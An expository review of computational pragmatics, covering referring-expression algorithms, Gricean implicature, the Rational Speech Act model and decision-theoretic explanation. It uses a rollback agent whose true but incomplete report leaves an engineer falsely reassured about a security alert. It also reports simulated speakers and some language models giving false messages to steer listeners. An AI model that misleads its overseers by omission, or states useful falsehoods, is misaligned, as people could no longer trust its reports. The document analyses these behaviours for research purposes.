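Small changes in wording can suggest different things. If the only trees nearby are a pine and an oak, "Wait for me by the pine" is clear. "The tree that has pinecones" suggests that it may not be a real pine, because the speaker avoided the obvious word. "The 50-foot-high pine" suggests that there is another pine of a different height. "The sugar pine" may suggest that the speaker wants to show off knowledge of botany.

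An obvious remedy is to use the shortest description that identifies the object. Reiter showed that finding it can be very hard. Suppose there are three objects: A is a brown wooden table, B is a brown wooden chair and C is a black wooden chair. The speaker wants to identify B, and can use any of its three properties:

| Property of B | Objects it rules out |
|---|---|
| Chair | A |
| Wooden | None |
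| Brown | C |

A successful description must rule out both A and C. No single property rules out both, but "chair" and "brown" together do, so the shortest description is "the brown chair."

This is an example of the minimum set cover problem, the task of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here, the items are the objects to rule out, and each property of the target gives a set, made up of the objects that lack it. Any set cover problem can also be turned into a description problem by creating one object for each item and, for each set, giving the target a property that only the objects in that set lack. A fast way to find the shortest description would therefore solve every set cover problem quickly too. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

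The simplest method is to try every description with one property, then every description with two, and so on. If there are N useful properties and the shortest description needs L of them, the number of descriptions to check is at most:

Σ N! / (i! (N − i)!), summed from i = 1 to L

With 10 properties and a shortest description that uses 3 of them, there are 175 combinations to check. With 20 properties and a description of 4, there are over 6,000, and with 50 and 5, over two million. A modern computer could handle that many, but 100 properties and a description of 8 would require checking about 200 billion. Reiter points out that some other method might be fast in most realistic cases, since NP-hardness concerns the worst cases.

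Programs that explain decisions also have many more options to choose from as explanations get longer. Horacek's four-part explanation has 15 non-empty subsets, but a 20-part explanation has more than a million, and the program must simulate a listener for each one it tries. Zukerman and McConachy showed that finding their most concise combination of statements is also NP-hard. WISHFUL-II used a heuristic search and took less than two seconds to choose up to ten statements.

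### Settling for a description that is short enough

Reiter's solution was to look for a description that no small change would improve. This requires three weaker rules:

- **No unnecessary components.** Remove any property that the description does not need.
- **Local brevity.** Replace several properties with a single one if that makes the description shorter. "The chipped blue cup" should become "the large cup" if both identify it.
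- **Lexical preference.** Use the everyday word when it is enough, such as "car" instead of "vehicle" or "Porsche."

A program can satisfy all three in polynomial time, given some restrictions on how it represents objects and words. Unnecessary properties are easy to find because adding a true property never brings back an object that another property has ruled out. The program can therefore remove unnecessary properties one at a time, checking after each removal that the description still identifies the object.

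The same method fails for unnecessary *words*. "The child holding a slice of pumpkin pie" and "the child holding a pumpkin" might identify the same child. To shorten the first to the second, a program must delete "slice", "of" and "pie" together, because deleting any one of them alone does not produce a successful description. The program might have to try every combination of words and work out what each combination means. Reiter therefore applies the rules to the meaning of a description before the program puts it into words.

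Reiter's rules are limited as a way to prevent false conclusions because they don't predict specific conclusions and check whether they are true, as Joshi and colleagues and Horacek do. The rules rest on the assumption that a description will not mislead if it is suitably brief and uses ordinary words. That may be reasonable for pointing out a chair. But brevity is often the problem in an explanation, and a rule that removes unnecessary components would not make the rollback agent mention the security alert.

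### Diagrams that suggest too much

Pictures can also carry false implicatures. In *Avoiding Unwanted Conversational Implicatures in Text and Graphics*, Marks and Reiter (1990) presented two systems designed to avoid them, FN for text and ANDD for network diagrams, such as one showing the parts of a computer's disk system.

A diagram can show every part and connection correctly and still mislead. *Grice for graphics* (Oberlander, 1995) describes several of Marks and Reiter's examples. If one queue is drawn with a different line width, viewers will assume that it differs from the other queues in some way. If the disks appear in two clusters, viewers will look for two kinds of disk. Too much order can be as misleading as too little, since symbols arranged by size suggest that the parts they represent have a similar ranking. Oberlander therefore proposes extending Grice's maxim of manner to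 require that a diagram be as orderly as necessary, but no more.

Words can cancel these suggestions, just as they cancel implicatures in speech. The label "Not to scale" is a common example, and a legend could add that the choice of fonts has no meaning.

### Learning from how people describe things

Reiter later decided that even the weaker rules were stricter than necessary. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) compared four ways to choose a description. The table applies their running time estimates to a case with 20 known properties, 50 other objects and 4 properties in the final description.

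| Method | How it works | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| Full brevity | Tries every combination, shortest first | Over 6,000 descriptions, each checked against the other objects |
| Greedy heuristic | Repeatedly adds the property that rules out the most remaining objects | 4,000 steps |
| Local brevity | Starts with a greedy description and improves it | A small multiple of 4,000 steps |
| Incremental algorithm | Goes through properties in a fixed order and keeps any that rules out something new | 200 steps |

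The greedy heuristic can include unnecessary words. In one example with seven cups, "plastic" rules out the most cups, so the program chooses it first. It then has to add "large" and "red", which produces "the large red plastic cup", although "the large red cup" would have been enough.

Dale and Reiter preferred the incremental algorithm, which can also include unnecessary words, partly because people do the same. In a typical experiment, participants see a white bird, a black cup and a white cup. Asked to identify the bird, they usually say "the white bird", even though "the bird" would do. Pechmann's eye-tracking experiments also showed that people start speaking before they have looked at all the objects. They might say "white" to exclude the black cup, then notice the white cup and add "bird" to exclude it.

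The incremental algorithm behaves similarly. It produces "the white bird" if colour comes first on its list, but only "the bird" if the type of object comes first. It always includes a noun, but adds any other property only if that rules out an object not already excluded. If the bird and both cups were white, it would leave out "white." Dale and Reiter used the algorithm in IDAS, a system that generated documentation for complex electronic machinery, where most descriptions needed no more than two modifiers.

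Dale and Reiter concluded that programs should not interpret Grice's maxims too literally. If people regularly include unnecessary words without confusing each other, a program can too. The evidence was indirect, because the experiments recorded what speakers said, not what listeners inferred. They also report a colleague's warning that participants may have mentioned colour because the experimenter's pictures made it seem important.

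In 1996, Dale and Reiter went further and argued that programs need not model the maxims at all. If a program includes only what serves one of its goals, and uses descriptions that are normal for the setting, listeners should not draw inappropriate conclusions. In casual conversation, "Give me the Staedtler pen" might suggest that the speaker prefers that brand, but in a stockroom it only identifies the pen. They accepted that listeners might sometimes still draw unintended conclusions from such a program's descriptions.

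Oberlander (1998), in *Do the Right Thing . . . but Expect the Unexpected*, replied that what people say is not always what listeners expect. When participants continued a sentence beginning "John gave the book to Bill so he", they almost always used "he" to mean John. But in reading experiments, people read such sentences faster when "he" meant Bill. A program that copied human writers would therefore produce the version that readers find harder. This result shows that a program cannot learn what listeners will conclude just by copying speakers. It concerns pronouns, though, so it does not show that the incremental algorithm fails at describing objects.

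Relying on goals is also riskier for explanations than for descriptions. It does little harm if someone wonders why the speaker mentioned a brand of pen. But an agent whose only goal is to give a reason for a rollback can achieve it by mentioning the latency test, without considering what the engineer will conclude about security.

### Why hand-written rules did not scale

The rules worked best in small, closed domains, where a designer could list nearly everything a listener might know or need to know. They were also easy to inspect: if Horacek's program left out a fact, the designer could trace which inference was supposed to supply it and correct the rule if it was wrong. Because these programs predicted specific conclusions, they could address specific errors, such as the belief that wombats hop.

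But each rule covers only the inferences its designer thought of. To handle Kehler's sentences about the fired employee, a designer would have to list every plausible reason for firing someone, such as embezzlement, lateness and inexperience. Even a complete list would cover only one kind of event.

The programs also needed a detailed account of what each listener believed. Horacek used three stereotypes of users and had to know which one fit the person asking. Planning one text for several user models at once is even harder. IDAS assumed that users could see any property it might mention. When such assumptions are wrong, the program may overlook mistakes the listener will make while blocking others that were never likely.

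Most of the rules also treated an inference as something a listener either draws or doesn't. Kirfel and colleagues later found that people are often only fairly confident in an inference, and that they differ from one another. Zukerman's probabilities could represent this, but they were specific to individual rules, so each new rule needed its own.

The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence from readers. Horacek and the WISHFUL-II paper give examples of their programs' output but report no measurements of what people concluded from it. Zukerman planned to compare students' responses to the algebra planner's explanations with their responses to textbooks, but the system was not yet complete in 1992.

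## How does a probabilistic model compute what a listener will conclude?

The hand-written rules needed a separate probability for every inference. Bayes' rule did better in the experiments by Kirfel and colleagues, but only because they had first measured how often speakers choose each explanation. The rational speech act (RSA) model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, calculates those rates instead of measuring them. It assumes that speakers choose words for their effect on a listener, and that listeners ask what would have led a speaker to choose those words. A designer lists the possible situations and reports, and a few formulas give a probability for each conclusion.

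### A chain of speakers and listeners

If a speaker thinks about a listener who is thinking about the speaker, the reasoning never ends, as the blog post *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* points out. RSA avoids this by starting with an imaginary listener who does not think about the speaker at all. Each later step reasons about the one before it. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out the first three steps, and Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, extend the chain to a fourth and beyond:

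- **Literal listener:** L₀(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) · P(w)
- **Informative speaker:** S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(w | u) − C(u)])
- **Pragmatic listener:** L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)
- **Anticipating speaker:** S₂(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [log L₁(w | u) − C(u)])

Here u is an utterance and w is a world, one way things might be. P(w) is the prior, or how probable the listener thought w was before hearing anything. T(u, w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying it. ∝ means "is proportional to", so each calculation ends by scaling the results to add up to 1.

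The literal listener rules out every world in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The informative speaker knows the true world and scores each utterance by the logarithm of the probability the literal listener would then give that world, minus a penalty for the utterance. The speaker prefers utterances with higher scores and never says anything false, because a false utterance would give the true world a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from the utterance to the worlds in which the informative speaker would probably have chosen it. The anticipating speaker uses the same formula as the informative speaker, but with the pragmatic listener in place of the literal one.

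The rationality parameter α controls how strongly a speaker favours the best utterance. As α approaches 0, the speaker becomes equally likely to choose any true utterance. If α is 1 and the model doesn't penalise utterances for effort, such as length, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that a listener who hears it would give the true world. With a very high α, the speaker almost always chooses the best utterance.

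Scontras and colleagues match the parts of the speaker's formula to Grice's maxims. The ban on false utterances corresponds to quality, the preference for informative ones to quantity, and utterance cost to manner.

Papers number and name these steps differently. The listener that Bergen and colleagues call L₁ is L₂ in Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, where L₁ is a listener who thinks the speaker picks true utterances at random. Many papers call the informative speaker the "pragmatic speaker", and some write λ instead of α.

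### The rollback report worked through

Suppose the engineer knows that the latency test, the security alert or both caused the rollback, and considers the three possibilities equally likely. The agent can report "latency", "security" or "latency and security", with no penalty for the longer report. If both caused the rollback, the two shorter reports are still true.

After hearing "latency", the literal listener rules out the world in which security was the only cause. The listener then considers it equally likely that latency was the only cause and that both were causes.

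If latency was the only cause, the only true report is "latency", so the informative speaker always gives it. If both causes are real, all three reports are true. The literal listener assigns the true world a probability of 1/2 after hearing either short report and 1 after hearing the full one. With α = 1, the speaker therefore says "latency" 25% of the time, "security" 25% and "latency and security" 50%.

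The pragmatic listener compares how likely the report "latency" was in each world:

L₁(latency only | "latency") = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

The literal listener assigned a probability of 50% to each possibility, while the pragmatic listener assigns 80% to the exhaustive reading, latency only, and 20% to the alternative.

With α = 4, the speaker raises each of those values to the fourth power before scaling. The weights become 1/16, 1/16 and 1, so when both causes are real, the speaker says only "latency" about 5.6% of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears only "latency" then assigns about 95% probability to latency being the sole cause and 5% to both causes being real.

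| When both causes are real | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief in "both" after hearing "latency" | 50% | 50% |
| Pragmatic listener's belief in "both" after hearing "latency" | 20% | 5% |
| Informative speaker gives the full report | 50% | 89% |
| Anticipating speaker gives the full report | 71% | over 99.9% |

The anticipating speaker gives the full report more often because it gives the short ones less weight. It calculates that "latency" would leave the engineer with only a 20% belief in the truth, so the three reports have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 1, and the probability of the full report is 1/1.4, or about 71%. In the other 29% of cases, the speaker still gives an incomplete, misleading report. RSA makes better reports more likely but does not rule out bad ones, so whether this is acceptable depends on what the designer sets the speaker to optimise.

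Because the agent could have given a fuller report, the engineer infers something from its leaving out security, and infers more if they think the agent is careful. If the engineer believes the agent picks true reports at random, "latency" leads to a 75/25 split. The split is 80/20 at α = 1 and 95/5 at α = 4. An agent's omissions are therefore more misleading when it has a reputation for thorough reports.

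### When the full report is costly

An agent may have a reason to keep its report short, such as a character limit on alerts. RSA represents this by giving the full report a cost. The table shows the pragmatic listener's odds of latency only against both, after hearing "latency":

| Cost of the full report | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80/20 | 95/5 |
| 0.5 | 76/24 | 81/19 |
| 1 | 73/27 | 70/30 |
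| 2 | 69/31 | 67/33 |

The inference weakens as the full report takes more effort to give, because the engineer has another explanation for the omission. But the odds never fall to 50/50. Even if the agent could not give the full report at all, an agent with two real causes would say "security" half of the time, so an engineer who heard "latency" would still conclude that latency alone was twice as likely as both causes.

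At a cost of 1 or more, a higher α weakens the engineer's inference from an omission instead of strengthening it. The full report doubles the literal listener's belief in the truth, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the speaker's utility before the cost is subtracted. A more rational speaker therefore gives the full report more often if its cost is below 0.69, and omits it more often if the cost is above that.

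This reversal depends on assuming that the speaker weighs the cost. Scontras and colleagues suggest that some utterances may instead be rare because they do not come to mind easily, which a more rational speaker would not treat as a reason to avoid them. In their formula for this case, α does not multiply the penalty. A penalty equal to a cost of 1 then gives 89/11 at α = 4, instead of 70/30. A designer therefore has to decide whether the engineer will assume that a report is short because the speaker wanted to save effort or because a longer one did not come to mind.

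### What the designer has to supply

The arithmetic is simple, but the results depend on the inputs. The designer has to supply the possible worlds, the alternatives, the priors, what the speaker knows and the value of α.

With two possible causes, there are three possible worlds in which at least one cause is real, and with ten there are 1,023. The number of worlds also affects the strength of an inference. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies." "Some" is much less informative about how many Alex ate if there were ten cookies than if there were three. A speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all ten would therefore have a stronger reason to say "all", so "some" should suggest "not all" more strongly. Degen knew of no detailed test of this prediction.

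The relevant worlds also depend on the question. According to Degen, listeners are more likely to infer "not all" from "some" when it answers "Did Alex eat all of the cookies?" than when it answers "Did Alex eat any?" Similarly, an engineer who asks whether latency played any part should infer less from the answer "latency" than one who asks for every reason.

**Alternatives.** Suppose the agent could also have said "latency alone", at no cost. An agent with only one cause to report would choose that phrase two-thirds of the time, so plain "latency" would be weaker evidence of a single cause. The odds of a single cause would fall from 80/20 to 57/43 at α = 1, and from 95/5 to 51/49 at α = 4, which almost removes the exhaustive reading.

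Linguists call this the symmetry problem. For "some", the alternatives are "all" and "some but not all". Bergen and colleagues solve it by giving the longer phrase a higher cost, so that listeners do not expect to hear it and learn little from its absence. This works less well for the rollback report because "latency alone" is no longer than "latency and security". Giving both a cost of 1 raises the odds only to 61/39 at α = 1. If engineers do conclude that latency was the only cause, the designer would have to leave "latency alone" off the list or find a reason agents rarely say it.

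RSA, like Grice's maxims, gives no general way to choose the list of alternatives. Degen writes that RSA "simply is not a theory of alternatives" and counts this as a possible advantage, since researchers can test which list best fits the data. For example, experiments support including number words among the alternatives to "some".

Suppose the engineer thinks two causes rarely coincide and gives "both" a prior of 10% and the other worlds 45% each. If the literal listener still treats the worlds as equally likely, the pragmatic listener at α = 1 gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1 × 0.25), or about 95%, that the named cause acted alone. Equal priors gave the same answer at α = 4. We therefore could not tell from the engineer's conclusion alone whether it came from trust in the agent or a belief that double failures are rare. A reminder that double failures are common would help only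 in the second case.

Models also differ on whether the literal listener shares these priors. If it does, the answer here would be 97%. Researchers sometimes measure priors directly, for example by asking people how likely various prices are. Frank and Goodman measured them by telling participants that a speaker had used an unknown word and asking which object the speaker probably meant.

**What the speaker knows.** The formulas so far assume that the agent knows every cause. If it has only made some observation o, it can average over the worlds that o leaves open:

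U(u; o) = Σ P(w | o) · log L₀(w | u) − C(u), summed over all worlds w

An agent that cannot see the security log knows only that the latency test failed. It never gives the full report, which might be false and would again bring in the logarithm of zero. It says "latency" whether or not there was a security alert, so an engineer who knows the agent cannot see the log should stay at 50/50 on whether there was an alert. If the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the agent could see the log, the result at α = 1 is 62/38. This calculation quantifies the reasoning in Grice's example of the traveller in France.

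People do adjust in this direction. Scontras and colleagues describe experiments by Goodman and Stuhlmüller in which participants were less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" when the speaker had seen only part of the evidence.

Researchers cannot directly look up the rationality parameter α for a given engineer, so they usually fit it to data. Scontras and colleagues report that most models use values between 0 and 20. The effect of α is also hard to separate from that of the number of steps in the chain. In the rollback example, a listener who reasons about the anticipating speaker at α = 1 is 87.5% sure that latency was the only cause, and an ordinary pragmatic listener with α of about 2.3 is equally sure. The two listeners could reach different conclusions in another situation, where a system with the wrong setting would misjudge how misleading a short report is.

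### Does the literal listener belong there?

Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, object that Grice's account has no useful place for a literal listener, someone who understands only the literal meaning. They work in relevance theory, a rival approach in which listeners accept the first easily reached interpretation that is as relevant as they expected. In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies, "I don't want to drink energizing drinks at this time of day." Peter supplies the premise that coffee is an energising drink and concludes that she doesn't want any. Mary expected him to do this when she chose her answer, and Peter can see that she did. Neither of them needs to imagine a literal listener.

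On this view, RSA's first speaker is "naive" because it chooses words for a listener unlike any it will address. Unger and Buschmeier think this suits only simple games with a few words and no meaning beyond the literal.

RSA modellers can reply that they never claimed such listeners exist. Degen describes the literal listener as a "dummy" component that connects the calculation to the meanings of words. Scontras and colleagues add that RSA describes the problem speakers and listeners have to solve, not the mental steps they take to solve it. On that view, the model should be judged by its predictions.

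The reply is reasonable for the pragmatic listener, but the criticism of the informative speaker still matters to anyone building an explaining system. That speaker assumes that "latency" leaves the engineer at even odds, when the engineer is 80% sure of something false. The anticipating speaker avoids this error by planning for a listener who draws implicatures, as Grice's speaker does. The coffee example also shows how much the model's result depends on its inputs. A designer could build in the fact that coffee is an energising drink, but would then have supplied by hand most of what Peter worked out for himself.

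Starting from literal meaning also limits what the basic model can predict. "John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework" mean roughly the same thing, but the longer sentence tends to suggest that he won't. Bergen and colleagues prove that basic RSA cannot produce this difference. The literal listener interprets the two sentences identically, so the speaker's choice between them depends only on the model's penalty for longer sentences. That penalty makes the speaker less likely to use the longer sentence by the same factor in every world, and the factor cancels when the pragmatic listener normalizes the probabilities. The pragmatic listener therefore also interprets the two sentences identically, however many rounds of reasoning the model adds.

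Basic RSA would also predict identical conclusions if the agent wrote that the release "did not succeed in passing the latency test" instead of "failed the latency test", although an engineer might wonder what the agent was hinting at with the odd wording. Bergen and colleagues address such cases by modeling a listener who is unsure exactly what each phrase means and infers the phrase's meaning and the speaker's message together.

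### How well does RSA predict people?

Researchers usually test RSA with reference games. In one of Frank and Goodman's games, a listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and has to guess which one the speaker means by "blue". A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. No single word picks out the blue square, so with equal priors and α = 1 the model predicts that the listener will give the blue square a 60% probability and the blue circle 40%.

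Frank and Goodman's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with people's answers. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that most of the trials did not test pragmatic reasoning. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In roughly another 40%, reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. Only about 17% resembled the blue square example, where reasoning about the speaker could single out one object. A model can score well on such a set of trials using only the literal meanings of the words.

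Sikos and colleagues therefore compared RSA with a simpler model that used only literal meaning and the prior, which they measured by asking people which object a speaker was most likely to talk about. In their first experiment, 3,374 people each completed one trial as a speaker, a listener or a judge of the prior. Speakers behaved much as RSA predicts. In the trials designed to test reasoning, when a more informative word was available, they chose it at least 90% of the time. RSA's predictions for listeners correlated with listeners' actual choices at 0.87, but the simpler model predicted those choices at least as well. Across three experiments, Sikos and colleagues found only modest signs that listeners reasoned about the speaker.

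An earlier replication they discuss supports RSA more than their summary suggests. Listeners saw a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Reasoning about the speaker would favour the green circle, but that was also the least eye-catching object.

| Word heard | Chose the green circle | Prediction from literal meaning and prior |
|---|---|---|
| "Green" | 64% | 29% |
| "Circle" | 35% | 17% |

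Sikos and colleagues treat the result for "green" as evidence of pragmatic reasoning and the result for "circle" as an effect of the blue circle's prominence. But in both cases, people chose the green circle about twice as often as prominence alone would predict. They may have reasoned about the speaker, or they may have given the prior less weight than the formula does.

These games are also weak evidence of how an engineer would read a report. Participants in the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues typically spent 12 seconds on a single choice, heard one word from a stranger and had little at stake. An engineer knows the agent, cares about the answer and may have read hundreds of the agent's reports.

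Mayn and colleagues tested more directly whether listeners infer more from a speaker they consider careful. Participants saw three shapes, including a red square and a red triangle, and received the message "red". They knew the sender could have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square", so a careful sender would probably have meant the square. Some participants believed the sender was an adult, and others believed it was a four-year-old. Both groups divided 100 points among the shapes to show which one they thought the sender meant.

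In the first experiment, with 79 participants, the square averaged 70.8 points when the sender was an adult and 57.3 when it was a child. The story about the child also involved sending messages to an alien, which might have affected the answers. A second experiment, with 160 participants, left out the alien, and the estimated gap was smaller, at about 7 points. The effect is in the direction that RSA predicts, but modest.

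Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. When Mayn and colleagues asked adult-group participants in the first experiment to explain their answers, 17 of the 40 described the reasoning about alternatives correctly and 16 said they had guessed. The child group's average is also too low for a pure RSA listener. Even a sender who picks true messages at random would say "red" every time for the square but only half the time for the triangle, so an RSA listener should give the square at least 67 points. The average of 57 suggests that many participants did not reason about the sender at all.

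Basic RSA can also give too much weight to what people already believe. In a study by Degen, Tessler and Goodman, participants read that John threw 15 marbles into a pool and that an observer said, "Some of the marbles sank." Participants tended to conclude that some had not sunk. But because marbles almost always sink, the formula predicts that listeners will keep thinking that all of them probably did. The researchers could match the participants' answers by adding the possibility that a listener takes an odd remark as a sign that the situation is unusual and sets the usual beliefs aside. An engineer who knows that latency failures and security alerts normally occur together might likewise hear "latency" and decide that this night was an exception.

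In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank describe other extensions that cover vague words, exaggeration, irony and metaphor. In each, the listener also infers something else, such as the speaker's goals or use of words. These extensions show that RSA is a flexible way to describe implicatures researchers have already studied, but they are weaker evidence that the basic formulas, with inputs chosen in advance, will predict what a particular engineer concludes from a new report.

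## What should the speaker optimise if it must not mislead?

In the rollback example, the anticipating speaker gave an incomplete report 29% of the time at α = 1, even though it predicted the engineer's conclusions perfectly. A listener model only forecasts what the engineer will believe after each report. The designer must also give the agent an objective for scoring those forecasts, and different objectives can favour different reports.

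The usual RSA objective is the log of the probability that the listener assigns to the exact truth. An alternative is decision value, which measures how good the listener's actions are after hearing the explanation. A designer could also impose a false-belief cap, which forbids any utterance that would lead the listener to assign a named falsehood a probability above a set limit. The cap is an illustrative rule, not an established method.

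The usual objective treats all errors alike. Suppose two reports each leave the engineer only 20% sure of the truth, but the engineer's main mistake after the first is about when the rollback happened, and after the second is believing that there was no security problem. Both reports get the same score, although only the second mistake is dangerous. To score them differently, the agent needs to know what the engineer will do with the information.

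### Explanations that help someone act

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, presents a theory of explanation built around the listener's decisions. It extends RSA with a causal meaning for "because" and a decision that the listener faces.

In their model, a world consists of a causal structure, which specifies what depends on what, and the circumstances of the case. "F because X" is true in a world if X was an actual cause of F there. By the simplest test, X was an actual cause if F would not have happened without it. This test fails when each of two causes is enough on its own. If the failed latency test and the security alert would each have triggered the rollback, removing just one would not have prevented it, so neither passes the test. Harding and colleagues therefore require a definition of causation that counts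 both. Such definitions are typically based on whether F would have depended on X in other circumstances, such as a night with no security alert. Under such a definition, "I rolled back because the latency test failed" is true even if the alert alone would have been enough.

After hearing the explanation, the literal listener chooses an action. R(a, w) is the reward for taking action a in world w, and β controls how reliably the listener picks the action with the highest expected reward:

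π(a | u) ∝ exp(β · Σ L₀(w | u) · R(a, w)), summed over all worlds w

The speaker knows the true world and scores each explanation by the reward the listener will actually earn, on average:

U(u; w) = Σ π(a | u) · R(a, w), summed over all actions a

S(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [U(u; w) − C(u)])

This is the informative speaker's formula with decision value in place of the log probability.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby, also under a thatched roof, and asks Alice why the fire happened. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either causes fires. He considers four causal structures equally likely, and has to decide whether to replace his roof:

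| Bob's action | Only thatch matters | Only drought matters | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the thatch and the drought were both needed. Alice can truthfully blame either one. Each explanation rules out one of the four structures, so they are equally informative. But blaming the thatch is more useful to Bob, because it rules out the only structure in which he should keep his roof. An objective based on the probability of the truth gives Alice no reason to prefer that explanation.

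With β = 1, Bob replaces his roof 62% of the time if he hears no explanation, 73% if Alice blames the thatch and 58% if she blames the drought. If Bob always took the action that looked best, he would replace the roof in all three cases, and the two explanations would be equally useful.

Those figures assume that Bob interprets Alice literally. If he instead expects her to always choose the more useful explanation, he will conclude from "because of the drought" that only drought matters, since she would have blamed the thatch in every other case. He then replaces his roof only 27% of the time. Alice's true explanation has a false implicature, which leaves Bob with a fire risk.

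### When an explanation is worse than none

Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the reward the pragmatic listener earns after hearing it, minus the reward he would have earned with no explanation:

Goodness(u; w) = Σ π_L(a | u) · R(a, w) − Σ π_prior(a) · R(a, w), summed over all actions a

Here π_L is the pragmatic listener's choice of action, and π_prior is his choice based only on what he already believed. In the roof example, blaming the thatch has a goodness of about 0.11 and blaming the drought about −0.35. A negative value means Alice would have helped Bob more by saying nothing.

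Another of their examples is closer to the rollback report. Bob is late to meet Alice and Charlie, and he forgot Charlie's birthday the week before. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross. Bob already plans to apologise for being late, but he wants to mention the birthday only if it is part of the reason. He earns 1 for the right apology and −1 for the wrong one, and Alice has time to name only one cause.

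Suppose Charlie is cross only because Bob was late, and Alice tells Bob, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness mattered, but he can now infer that the birthday did not, because Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. If both speaker and listener always choose the best option, this explanation has a goodness of 1. If Charlie is cross about both, Alice's words are still true, but Bob draws the same conclusion, which is now false, and the goodness is −1.

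Goodness therefore penalises a false implicature if it leads the listener to act badly. But the speaker plans for the literal listener, whereas goodness depends on the pragmatic listener, so a speaker can follow its rule and still choose an explanation with negative goodness. To avoid this, an explaining system should calculate decision value for the pragmatic listener, just as the anticipating speaker calculates the probability of the truth for that listener.

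### When the speaker does not know the decision

A speaker who is unsure what the listener has to decide can weight the reward for each possible decision by that decision's probability and add up the results. If she cannot list the possible decisions, Harding and colleagues suggest using a manipulation game instead. The listener imagines a range of circumstances, with common ones appearing more often, and chooses one thing to change. He scores a point whenever changing it would change whether the outcome happens. The game rewards explanations that help people control similar outcomes in future.

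For example, suppose that 10% of houses are thatched and there is a drought 60% of the time. The listener's average scores would be:

| What the listener changes | Both causes are needed | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The roof | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The drought | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When both causes are needed, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, which is 60% of the time. When either cause is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought. A helpful speaker should therefore cite the rare cause, thatch, in the first case and the common cause, drought, in the second. People's explanations show the same pattern, and Kirfel and colleagues based their experiments on it.

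The game suits the rollback report less well because players can change only one thing. If either problem alone would trigger a rollback, the engineer has to fix both before releasing the version again, but the game doesn't reward players for learning that.

### Useful falsehoods

The speaker in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* maximises decision value, so unlike the speaker in basic RSA, it may say something false if doing so leads the listener to a better action.

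The formula comes from *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), which found that such a speaker often says false things. In the paper's simulations, a listener chose one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knew these values and could make one claim to the listener about the value of a colour or shape. If circles were worth 1 point and the best object was a circle, the speaker might falsely say that circles were worth 2, to make the listener more likely to choose that object.

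They compared a belief speaker, who maximised the log probability of the truth, with an action speaker, who tried to get the listener to pick the best object, and a combined speaker, who maximised decision value. The table gives averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects:

| Speaker | True messages | Listener chose the best object | Average reward in this choice | Average reward across all choices |
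|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The combined speaker more than doubled the listener's reward in the immediate choice, but mostly by saying false things. Its messages were slightly less useful than the belief speaker's when the listener relied on them in other choices.

Planning for more decisions made the combined speaker more truthful. When it planned for all nine objects at once, 53% of its messages were true, and the average reward across all choices rose to 0.95. When it also picked the highest-scoring message every time, all its messages were true and the average reward rose to 1.28. These results support using a broad decision problem, such as the manipulation game, when the speaker does not know exactly what the listener will do. But the simulations used a literal listener, so they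 do not show whether broader planning also prevents false implicatures.

In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues added a separate score for truth. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, give the formula, to which a cost for each utterance can be added:

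U = λ · (decision value) + (1 − λ) · (truth score)

The truth score is 1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's reward. In the 2023 experiments, people fell between these extremes and traded truth against reward gradually. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a code implementation of the model, lists the fitted values. When participants could choose from 30 messages, λ was 0.55 without steering, 0.35 when the experimenters encouraged truthfulness and 0.85 when they encouraged relevance.

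Language models have made similar trade-offs between helpfulness and truthfulness. Liu and colleagues had seven models, all now long out of date, act as guides helping tourists choose mushrooms. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step made their advice more helpful but often less truthful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo remained truthful in every trial. The smaller models' behaviour suggests that more reasoning about a listener's needs does not by itself make a speaker honest.

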